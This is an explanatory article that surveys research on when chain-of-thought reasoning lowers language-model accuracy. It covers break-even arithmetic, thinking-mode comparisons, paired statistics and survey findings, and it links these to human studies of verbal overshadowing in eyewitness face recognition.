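# Task types on which chain-of-thought reasoning lowers accuracy

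## What it means for chain of thought to lower accuracy

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer, either because a prompt asks for it or because developers trained the model to write it. Direct answering means giving the final answer without writing any reasoning first. Chain of thought often raises accuracy, and *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the gains are mostly in mathematics and logic.

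On some other kinds of task, models answer less accurately when they write out their reasoning first. Researchers have reported this when models learn patterns that are hard to state, infer rules from examples, recognise images, classify text or follow exact instructions. Several of these tasks came from psychology, where earlier experiments had found that people sometimes do worse after putting what they know into words.

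The CoT effect is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with direct answering on the same questions, in percentage points. A negative value means chain of thought lowered accuracy.

### One question answered both ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. The prompt opened with a demonstration, meaning one solved problem. When the demonstration's answer was a bare number, the model copied that format and answered 27. When the demonstration also showed its arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

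In 2022 a user had to ask a model for a chain of thought. A reasoning model produces a long one by default because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct outputs). Many recent models also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the built-in reasoning on or off. Researchers most often use the Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released in 2025, in the experiments below. Alibaba trained the largest of them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts an empty thinking block, a pair of markers with nothing between them, and the model answers directly after it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) briefly describes the switch.

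### Why written reasoning can mislead

A model draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. With direct answering that text is the question x, and the chance of the correct answer a is p(a | x). With chain of thought the model first writes a chain r, and the chance becomes p(a | x, r). Averaged over all the chains that the model might write, this is

Σ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r), summed over r.

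This average isn't necessarily higher than p(a | x), because an error in the reasoning can carry through to the answer. If the model writes "23 − 20 = 13" instead of "23 − 20 = 3", the easy continuation is 19 instead of 9.

Wei and colleagues ran two controls with Google's LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. In one, the model gave its reasoning after the answer. In the other, it wrote a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. Both did about as well as direct answering. The benefit of chain of thought therefore came from what the text said and from its place before the answer, which means that errors in the text can carry into the answer. Smaller models in the study wrote chains that were "fluent but illogical" and scored lower than when they answered directly.

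In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately inserted an unhelpful passage at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. The passage was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a faulty solution to the right question. They tested R1-Distill models, reasoning models from early 2025 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, science and coding. Accuracy fell with all four kinds of passage. Most of the models could recognise an unrelated passage when asked to judge it, yet they tended to continue it when it appeared in their own reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a faulty solution helped a good deal, but accuracy stayed far below what the models reached without an inserted passage.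 Because the researchers wrote or chose the passages, the experiment doesn't show how often a model's own reasoning misleads it.

Better evidence that written reasoning changes a model's answer comes from interrupting the reasoning. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. They stopped the reasoning at successive points and made the model answer at each. Early on, the models tended to accept the everyday reading ("not all"), but by the end they had often switched to the strictly logical one, on which "some" is compatible with "all". Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading 28 percentage points less often with thinking on than with it off. The shift towards logic, for "some" or for "or", appeared in 30 of 40 open models, though DeepSeek-V4 moved the other way on "some".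 These figures mostly measure which reading a model chose. Where both readings are legitimate, a shift between them shows that the reasoning changed the answer, but it doesn't count as a loss of accuracy.

### When a loss should be expected

An illustrative model helps here. Sort the chains that a model writes into sound ones and flawed ones. Let q be the share that is sound, a1 the accuracy after a sound chain and a0 the accuracy after a flawed one. Then

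accuracy with CoT = q·a1 + (1 − q)·a0.

Let d be the accuracy of direct answering. If a1 is larger than a0, chain of thought loses to direct answering whenever

q < (d − a0) / (a1 − a0).

Suppose a model already does well on a task when it answers directly, with accuracy d = 0.70. With chain of thought, its accuracy is a1 = 0.95 when the chain is sound and a0 = 0.25 when it is not. The break-even share of sound chains is (d − a0)/(a1 − a0) = 0.45/0.70, so chain of thought raises accuracy only if more than about 64% of the chains are sound. On a task that the model can hardly do directly, with d = 0.20, a1 = 0.95 and a0 = 0.05, the break-even share is 0.15/0.90, or about 17%.

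Suppose that 60% of the chains are sound on each task. Reasoning then lowers accuracy from 70% to 67% on the first task and raises it from 20% to 59% on the second. The reasoning is equally good on both, so the difference comes mostly from how accurate the model is without it. A drop in accuracy on a task is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons badly there.

These numbers are invented, and sorting chains into two bins is crude, but there is some evidence on a0 for arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in a right answer and found only two that got there by coincidence. Among 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% had minor errors and the rest had major ones. If those samples are typical and the model is right no more than half the time, fewer than 4% of flawed chains end in the right answer. On a yes/no question, a flawed chain can be right by luck about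 half the time, so a0 is higher and a flawed chain does less harm.

Some tasks may have no sound chain in words. If even the best description of a face leaves out what distinguishes it from similar faces, a1 is below d, the break-even share exceeds 1, and careful reasoning can't close the gap. Flawed chains may also repeat the same mistake across attempts, which would make a majority vote over several attempts a weaker remedy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared wrong answers from the same models with reasoning on and off, and found in all 10 comparisons that the wrong answers agreed with one another more often with reasoning on.

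### Three comparisons that papers report as one

One way to measure the effect of chain of thought is to give the same model two prompts, one that says "think step by step" and one that asks for the answer immediately. Sprague and colleagues did this with 14 models and 20 datasets. The comparison shows whether asking for reasoning changes that model's accuracy under those two wordings. Sprague and colleagues point out that the reasoning prompt also uses more computation, but this favours chain of thought, so it is a poor explanation for a loss of accuracy. A faulty direct-answer baseline is a more serious worry, and they checked that their direct prompts produced the answer early in the output. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, reports that some reasoning models keep reasoning after an instruction to answer directly, which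 makes the method less reliable for them.

In a **same-weights comparison**, the experimenter runs one model with thinking on and with thinking off. Both runs use the same weights (the numbers set by training), so a difference in training cannot explain the result. This is the best evidence available on whether built-in reasoning lowers accuracy, and the answer can differ between closely related models. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports results on a test of spatial reasoning from images. Thinking lowered the score of Qwen3.5-4B from 58.6 to 54.0 but raised that of the larger Qwen3.5-27B from 53.4 to 67.0. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on single characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with thinking off when the prompt included one demonstration, while Gemma4-31B scored essentially the same either way on four of the tasks.

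However, the switch does not always cleanly separate reasoning from direct answering. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) documents how five companies' switches work. The lowest setting of Google's Gemini 3 Flash reduces reasoning without turning it off, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does not offer even that setting, so nobody outside Google can run a direct-answer baseline on it through the same control. The amount of reasoning with thinking on also varies. At each company's light setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen3.5-397B averaged 2,639. The method of turning thinking off can also affect the result. When Kou and colleagues forced an empty thinking block on Qwen3-8B instead of using its own switch, the measured shift for "some" grew from 28 points to 40.

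A limit on output length can also cause a large loss of accuracy that has little to do with bad reasoning. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 87.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on, when both modes were limited to 256 tokens. Of the thinking responses, 98.6% hit the limit, and the few that finished were all correct. At 2,048 tokens, the two modes were equally accurate.

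Some experiments compare a reasoning model with an ordinary model, often from the same company. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) did this with questions about what other people believe and want. The reasoning models scored higher on one benchmark, ToMBench, but scored lower in every pairing on another, ToMATO. Such a result can help someone choose between the two models, but it can't isolate the effect of the reasoning text because the models also differ in their training.

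In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored conversations in which models gave emotional support. A comparison across models had suggested that reasoning hurts, but they retracted that reading after switching thinking on and off within 11 models. None got significantly worse with thinking on, and the pooled change was +0.17 (95% interval −0.17 to +0.57). Their measure is a quality score given by other language models, so the result is only weak evidence about accuracy on questions with a right answer, but comparisons across models can mislead there too.

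Published averages sometimes mix the two designs. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) presents results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, which share the same weights, alongside results for DeepSeek R1 and V3, which are separate models. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), on sentiment analysis, first reports the thinking switch and the separately trained models in separate tables. It then pools 5 pairs of one kind with 7 of the other, so the pooled loss of 4.8 points on IMDB film reviews (in F1, a score that combines precision and recall) can't be attributed to thinking alone.

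### Counting the questions that change

Two accuracy figures hide how many individual answers changed. Since both conditions use the same questions, an experimenter can count the questions lost (right directly, wrong with chain of thought) and the questions gained (the reverse). Questions with the same result both times cancel out. With n questions,

CoT effect = (gained − lost) / n

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)²/n) / n.

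Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, chain of thought makes 100 correct answers wrong and 60 wrong answers correct. Accuracy changes by −4 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the 95% interval runs from about −6.5 to −1.5, which is fairly good evidence of a loss. If chain of thought instead makes 340 correct answers wrong and 300 wrong answers correct, the change is again −4 points, but the standard error is about 2.5 and the interval runs from −9 to +1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

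A reader who has only the two accuracies, say 50% and 46%, has to treat the runs as independent samples, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points in both cases. That is far too large in the first case and slightly too small in the second. The difference hardly matters for large effects. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which asks models to classify astronomical events, uses an independent-samples test on 1,500 questions per run. It reports gains from thinking of 7 to 12 points for Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.4, which are large enough to be significant under any sensible test. Many of the reported losses are smaller than these gains.

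By these counts, a perfect rule for choosing when to reason would add 6 points to direct answering in the first example and 30 in the second. Some of that gain may be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently under identical settings. In Madur's experiment, three repetitions of the same call disagreed on up to 7 of 100 moral dilemmas, depending on the model and mode, while turning thinking on changed the majority verdict on 1 to 9 of them. Counts of lost and gained questions are therefore more reliable when each condition runs several times. Kou and colleagues used three runs and paired their intervals by item.

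### Whether to reason, and for how long

Qwen3 has one control for turning thinking on and another for the number of tokens it may use, and the two correspond to different research questions. The CoT effect is the difference in accuracy between answering with reasoning and answering without it. Other research examines how the length of the reasoning affects accuracy, and Hu and colleagues summarise the findings as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises as chains get longer, peaks, and then falls. A chain past its best length may still be more accurate than a direct answer, so a falling curve alone does not show a negative CoT effect.

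Turning reasoning on can have opposite measured effects depending on how much reasoning is allowed. In the test with "some", Kou and colleagues found that, compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading 37 points more often with a budget of 128 tokens and 22 points less often with a budget of 1,024.

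## Symbolic and non-symbolic tasks: what the surveys found

Sprague and colleagues ran the broadest study of when chain of thought helps. They collected results from other papers and then ran their own tests, sorting the tasks by whether a question can be translated into a formal system. Their main conclusion is about gains from reasoning, but their appendix also lists the tasks on which models scored lower with it.

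### Three kinds of task

A symbolic task has a natural and agreed translation into a formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. "12 × 4" is a simple example. Sprague and colleagues describe the translation as a function f that turns a question q into a formal expression, which a solver can then evaluate:

answer = solve(f(q)).

A non-symbolic task has no such translation. Their example is a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, about where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Someone could write logical rules about cups and waterfalls, or simulate the physics, but two people would probably do it differently, and choosing the rules would be most of the work.

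Semi-symbolic tasks have a formal core surrounded by common sense. MuSR, a set of long puzzles written as stories, includes murder mysteries built on this rule:

motive(X) ∧ means(X) ∧ opportunity(X) ⇒ murderer(X).

Applying the rule is trivial, but it is difficult to decide whether, say, a quarrel over a will amounts to a motive. For that, f would need a language model to supply facts that the story never states explicitly. Sprague and colleagues therefore treat the distinction between symbolic and non-symbolic tasks as a spectrum. The distinction is still awkward to use. For example, they call the MuSR dataset semi-symbolic in their argument but count it as "soft reasoning" in their averages, along with reading comprehension.

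### What 110 papers reported

The researchers started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They assigned each task to one of 14 categories based on its description, without considering how models performed on it.

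Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

Some papers outside the three leading categories also reported large gains, and Sprague and colleagues looked for symbolic elements in their tasks. One navigation task depends on counting steps. A set of moral questions requires the model to combine two verdicts in one answer. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after seeing the gains, and most tasks contain something symbolic if one looks hard enough. A few cases, such as a task on judging the quality of dialogue, don't clearly fit the pattern.

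The collection leaves out models that take images, models fine-tuned to write chains of thought, and methods that call a model several times, so it provides no evidence about visual tasks or today's reasoning models.

### The same comparison on 14 models

For their own tests, Sprague and colleagues used 14 models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None was a reasoning model. These are the average accuracies without demonstrations in the prompt:

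| Category | Direct answering | Chain of thought | CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

GPT-4o, for example, rose from 58.8% to 95.8% on GSM8K. The small commonsense figure is consistent with the original chain-of-thought paper, where Wei and colleagues found no gain for GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA or on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts.

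Sprague and colleagues then tested whether the gains outside mathematics and symbolic tasks were larger than chance would produce. They used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the questions at random and recalculates the difference between the two methods. Comparing the methods for 14 models on 13 datasets took 182 tests, about nine of which would pass the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to about 0.00027. At that level, 59 comparisons (about 32%) showed a significant gain. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two broad exams that include mathematics, and 10 were on StrategyQA.

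The tests checked only for improvements, so they don't show how many losses were significant. The threshold is also hard to meet on small datasets. With 250 questions, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 55% is about 4.4 points if the runs are independent, so a gain would need to be roughly 15 points to pass.

### Equations, plans and execution

To find out which exam questions benefit, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and in the models' reasoning. This led them to find that checking only whether the question or the response contained an equals sign worked just as well.

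About 10% of MMLU questions met this test. Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.9 points overall on MMLU, and 1.8 of those points came from questions with an equals sign. Its accuracy rose by about 17 points on those questions and hardly changed on the rest. The share of the gain that came from questions with an equals sign varied widely between models, and Llama 3.1 70B's was near the top of the range. The share was 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. On MMLU Pro, which has more mathematics, it was more than half for every model. Qwen 2 7B gained overall on MMLU but lost slightly on questions without an equals sign, which took 0.5 points off its score while the others added 3.0.

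A user can't rely on the equals sign to decide in advance whether to ask for reasoning, because it may appear only in the model's chain of thought. For questions without mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found nothing that predicted when chain of thought would help.

They also investigated which part of the work benefits. Solving a word problem involves planning, which turns the text into a set of equations or a short program, and execution, which carries out the calculations. They had models write a plan and then finish in one of three ways: answer immediately, work through the plan in words, or pass it to a Python interpreter. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, a version with larger numbers:

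| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 39.1% | 12.8% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% |
| Plan, then Python | 94.4% | 68.0% |

Having a plan added only about 3 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from writing out the steps, which the interpreter did better than the model when the numbers were large. Chain of thought therefore helps mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results.

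A question about rivers and cups gains little from chain-of-thought reasoning because it has hardly any intermediate results to track, but this doesn't explain why reasoning would lower accuracy.

### Where scores fell

Chain-of-thought did not lower average accuracy in any of the five categories, but it did lower some models' accuracy in individual categories. Qwen 2 7B lost 5.0 points on soft reasoning and Phi-3 Small lost 1.5. On commonsense, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 2.1 and Llama 2 7B lost 0.5.

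Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets, some of which they scored in parts, making 27 tests and 378 pairings of a test with a model. Chain of thought scored lower than direct answering in about a quarter of the pairings. Averaged over the 14 models, it scored lower on six of the tests. The last column gives the average difference between the two methods when the prompt included demonstrations, which the researchers tried on 9 or 10 of the models.

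| Test | What it asks | Mean CoT effect | Models that scored lower | Mean effect with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR Team Allocations | Assign people in a story to jobs | −2.6 | 10 of 14 | +10.0 |
| SiQA | Judge everyday social situations | −1.3 | 9 of 14 | not tested |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday questions | −1.3 | 9 of 14 | +0.8 |
| MuSiQue | Combine facts from several passages | −1.2 | 8 of 14 | not tested |
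| LSAT logical reasoning | Analyse short arguments | −0.7 | 7 of 14 | −1.4 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | Answer questions on a passage | −0.4 | 8 of 14 | −3.6 |

Team Allocations has the largest average loss, but one demonstration reversed it. Phi-3 Small went from a loss of 14.4 points to a gain of 19.6. For the nine models tested both with and without the demonstration, the average change went from −5.1 points to +10.0. Sprague and colleagues think the last step of the problem is hard to follow from the instructions and clearer from an example. The loss is therefore poor evidence that this kind of puzzle is unsuited to reasoning.

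Failures to extract the model's final answer may explain part of the commonsense losses. The extraction software failed on 2.0 to 4.6% of the two Gemini models' chain-of-thought responses to the commonsense tests, and usually on less than 1% of their direct answers. On CommonsenseQA, it failed on 8.6% of chain-of-thought responses from Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell by 6.4 points. If these failures counted as wrong answers, they could account for much of the losses.

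Chain of thought lowers accuracy most persistently on reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When prompts included demonstrations, 8 of 10 models scored lower with chain of thought. Llama 3.1 8B fell by 10.1 points and the 70B version by 4.4. Unreadable answers don't explain these two drops, because the software could read every answer from both models. GPT-4o Mini gained 5.9 points.

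Chain of thought can also lower accuracy on fully symbolic tasks. With it, Mistral 7B dropped from 67.3% to 50.3% on the easier deduction problems in ContextHub, a logic dataset with three possible answers. All 14 models scored between 47% and 59% on this test with chain of thought, while their direct answers scored between 8% and 67%. Mistral lost accuracy mainly because its direct answers were unusually good. Llama 2 7B appeared to gain 39 points, but its direct score of 8.3% was far below the roughly one third expected from random guessing, so much of that gain reflects a faulty baseline. In a more recent example, Qwen3.6-27B did worse on the symbolic palindrome task in *SyntaxBench* with thinking on.

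### Why an average near zero can hide losses

An average effect of +0.7 points can include losses on many questions and large differences between models. On Team Allocations, the average effect was −2.6 points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 17.2 points and Phi-3 Small lost 14.4.

Gains and losses can also offset each other between tasks in the same subject. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) compares an instruction-tuned model with a separately trained thinking version on predictions about school students' work. The thinking version scored 3.4 points higher at judging how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, but 7.7 points lower at predicting which wrong option students choose most often. An average of the two would show a loss of about 2 points and hide the gain on the first task.

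Published results may also be biased towards gains. In a hypothetical example, if the true effect on some group of tasks were zero, measured effects scattered around it with a standard deviation of 3 points, and researchers left out half of the losses they found, the published average would be +0.8. That is close to the +0.7 that Sprague and colleagues calculated from the literature, though nobody knows how many losses actually went unpublished. Sprague and colleagues also took the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct prompt from each paper, which would favour reasoning if researchers had tried more versions of the reasoning prompt.

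Two facts suggest the bias is modest. Many of the 110 papers included the comparison without making it their main subject, so their authors had less reason to want a particular result. Sprague and colleagues also found small average gains outside mathematics and logic in their own tests, which don't depend on what others chose to publish.

Memorised test questions would make chain-of-thought reasoning look less helpful than it is. A model that has seen a question in training can recall the answer directly, so reasoning has little to add and more opportunity to lower accuracy. Sprague and colleagues give several reasons to trust their general conclusions anyway, including that they tested small models, which have less capacity to memorise, and used recent datasets such as MuSR.

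### Later surveys

Later work has mostly confirmed the gains on mathematics, though often with models that were already old at publication. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, all released in 2024. He preregistered the prediction that reasoning would help on problems that need a long series of dependent steps and add little where a model can reach the answer in a single pass. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the effect ranged from zero to 4.6 points, so no model lost accuracy. Scores without chain of thought reached 95% on ARC, which Kurtulush acknowledges may reflect memorised questions.

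*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) also tested 2024 models, comparing chain of thought with direct answering on 25 tasks. Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but lowered it on some of the tasks. The researchers then copied internal states from a chain of thought into the model as it processed the direct prompt, noted which ones led to the right answer, and used those to adjust the model's internal activity once before it replied. This raised accuracy to 85% and 86%, using a tenth of the tokens. Choosing the adjustment requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so the method isn't a practical alternative to reasoning. The results do suggest that a model can often reach an answer with little or no written reasoning, even when its ordinary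 direct answer is wrong.

Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School also found limited benefits in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). They asked models from 2024 and early 2025 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question many times. Prompting models without built-in reasoning to think step by step usually raised average accuracy a little, but it also made their answers more variable, and they sometimes missed questions they otherwise got right. Reasoning models gained little from the prompt and took longer to answer. Since those models reason anyway, their results measure the value of asking for more reasoning rather than the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning itself.

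*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison because it runs some models with thinking on and off. It covers 72 everyday subjects and a set of reasoning problems. According to the summary in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but it brings little or no gain in accuracy on simple factual questions and sometimes lowers it. Five Qwen3 models also wrote longer reasoning when a multiple-choice question had more options, even though the added options were irrelevant to the answer.

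Factual questions don't always follow that pattern. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 with thinking on and off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5). Thinking raised accuracy for most of the models, especially on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. Part of the change may come from models answering more often. On FRAMES, GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the questions at its minimum setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more than 58% with thinking off and gave more false answers with it on. If refusals count as failures, accuracy can therefore rise with thinking even when the model also makes more false claims.

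*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with V3, on competitive programming, which is close to the symbolic end of the spectrum. The reasoning versions did better on nearly every type of problem. The largest improvement was in combinatorics, where R1's rating was almost 1,400 points above V3's, although the two models also differ in training.

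Training on reasoning can lower accuracy outside the subject it covers. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained on worked reasoning with models trained on ordinary answers, using the same source material. With general material, the reasoning-trained models did better, with the largest gains on mathematics and open-ended questions. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning-trained model with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4, while an ordinary model with 14 billion scored 53.7. When the material was mostly mathematics, the smaller reasoning-trained models fell well behind on general tasks. Models trained on ordinary answers to the same material did not, so the researchers attribute the loss to the reasoning format rather than the subject.

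These surveys still contain little evidence on the tasks most likely to show large losses in accuracy. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a broad review, relies on Sprague and colleagues for the limits of chain of thought. Its clear cases of harm come from experiments by Liu and colleagues, who drew on psychology to test models on learning artificial grammars, recognising faces and learning rules with exceptions.

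## Human research on verbal overshadowing and harmful deliberation

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted experiments from psychology. The best known of these concern verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing something in words, such as a face, can make people worse at recognising it later.

Verbal overshadowing of faces is well established. Thirty-one laboratories repeated the original experiment and found the effect again, though its size depended heavily on timing. The claim that careful thought leads to worse choices between complicated options is much less well established, and a large replication found no reliable support for it. The findings on artificial grammars, categories with exceptions and insight problems are less certain than the finding on faces.

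None of this research implies that thinking in words is usually harmful. Liu and colleagues point out, for example, that people who deliberate longer do better on questions with an intuitive but wrong answer.

### The bank robbery experiment

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published the original experiments in 1990. Zwaan (2014) describes the procedure in *Verbal overshadowing*. Participants watched a 44-second film of a staged bank robbery and then worked on an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Some then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Finally, everyone tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs.

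Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes report in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* that 64% of those who had listed capitals picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described him. In another experiment in the 1990 paper, participants wrote the description straight after the film and waited 20 minutes before the line-up. The rates were 71% without a description and 49% with one.

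The name "verbal overshadowing" reflects a possible explanation for the effect. People remember more of a face than they can put into words, and *At a loss from words* suggests that describing the memory may make the part they can't describe harder to recall.

### Thirty-one laboratories repeat it

Other psychologists had mixed success in repeating the result. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants and found a small but statistically significant loss of accuracy. The effect size, on a scale close to that of a correlation coefficient, was 0.12, much smaller than in the original experiments.

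Small samples could explain much of the inconsistency. The studies in the meta-analysis averaged about 70 people per comparison. With 35 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two identification rates near 50% is about 12 percentage points. If the true loss were 16 points, the difference would not be statistically significant in roughly three out of four studies of that size.

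In 2014, Alogna and colleagues published a much larger test, a Registered Replication Report. In this format, many laboratories independently repeat an experiment using a protocol that reviewers have already vetted, and the journal publishes the results whatever they are (Association for Psychological Science, *New Insights Into Eyewitness Memory From Groundbreaking Replication Initiative*).

The project tested two versions of the experiment, partly by accident. Because of an error in the first protocol, participants described the robber straight after the film instead of just before the line-up. This happened to match the other experiment in the 1990 paper. Laboratories then ran the version that the organisers had intended. Wilson and colleagues give the share of participants who picked the robber:

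| When participants described the robber | Study | No description | Description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the film, 20 minutes before the line-up | Original | 71% | 49% | −22 |
| | Replication | 55% | 51% | −4 |
| 20 minutes after the film, just before the line-up | Original | 64% | 39% | −25 |
| | Replication | 54% | 38% | −16 |

The 4-point loss was statistically significant when the organisers pooled the results, but every laboratory's own confidence interval included zero. In 10 of the 31 laboratories, people who had described the robber did better than those who hadn't. Zwaan notes that anyone who had counted the significant results would have declared a failure to replicate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point loss, a single experiment would need about 2,400 people in each group, compared with about 150 for a 16-point loss.

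Zwaan, who took part in the project, had expected it to find no effect. His own laboratory didn't find a significant one, but the pooled results changed his mind. In his commentary *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), Schooler called the support for verbal overshadowing "unequivocal" and thought the results also helped explain why others had struggled to reproduce the effect.

In the version with the larger loss, participants waited longer between the film and the description, and they saw the line-up immediately after describing the robber. Either difference, or both together, could have increased the loss.

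### Three explanations

Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, reviewed three explanations.

According to the **content account**, the words used to describe a face interfere with the visual memory of it. A witness who guesses that the robber had a thin nose may later confuse that guess with what they saw and look for a thin nose in the line-up.

According to the **processing account**, describing a face changes how people look at faces. People recognise a face mostly as a whole but describe it one feature at a time. After describing a robber, they may keep looking at features one at a time when they see a line-up.

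Clare and Lewandowsky proposed the **criterion account** in 2004, according to which describing a face makes people more reluctant to choose anyone from a lineup. They may become more cautious because they notice how little they can say about the face.

These accounts lead to different predictions:

| Test | Content account | Processing account | Criterion account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the witness still tell the robber from an innocent person? | Less well | Less well | As well as before |
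| What if the witness has to choose someone? | Loss remains | Loss remains | Loss disappears |
| Does memory for a face that the witness did not describe suffer? | No | Yes | Only through caution |
| What if there is a long pause after the description? | Loss remains | Loss fades | No clear prediction |

### Caution or poorer recognition?

The original experiments and the 2014 replications always included the robber in the line-up, so declining to choose was a mistake. The results therefore couldn't show whether a witness who declined was cautious or had a poor memory.

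Clare and Lewandowsky also used line-ups without the robber. People who had described him did better on these because they more often declined to choose. When everyone had to choose someone, Clare and Lewandowsky found no verbal overshadowing. This is strong evidence that caution plays a part. However, Chin and Schooler cite other experiments that found verbal overshadowing even when people had to choose.

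Wilson and colleagues separated caution from recognition in four experiments. In two of them, each with about 1,200 students, a participant saw a single photograph of either the robber or an innocent man and had to decide whether he was the robber. Let H be the share of participants who correctly identified the robber and F the share who wrongly identified an innocent man. Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating ability from caution, uses two quantities:

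d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling the robber from someone else, and a higher c means that they are more reluctant to identify anyone. These are the identification rates, with d′ and c calculated from them:

| When participants wrote | Group | H | F | d′ | c |
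|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the film | No description | 65% | 29% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| | Description | 57% | 18% | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| 20 minutes later | No description | 68% | 25% | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| | Description | 43% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.57 |

In both experiments, people who had described the robber were more cautious. Those who described him straight after the film were no worse at telling him from an innocent man, but those who described him 20 minutes later were worse at it. Wilson and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a measure that also uses people's confidence in their answers. On that measure, describing the robber made no significant difference when done straight after the film but caused a significant loss when done 20 minutes later.

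The rates also allow a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed to the 25-point drop after a delayed description. If describing the robber had only made people more cautious, lowering F from 25% to 17% but leaving d′ at 1.14, they would have identified the robber about 57% of the time. On this calculation, caution accounts for about 11 of the 25 points and poorer recognition for the other 14.

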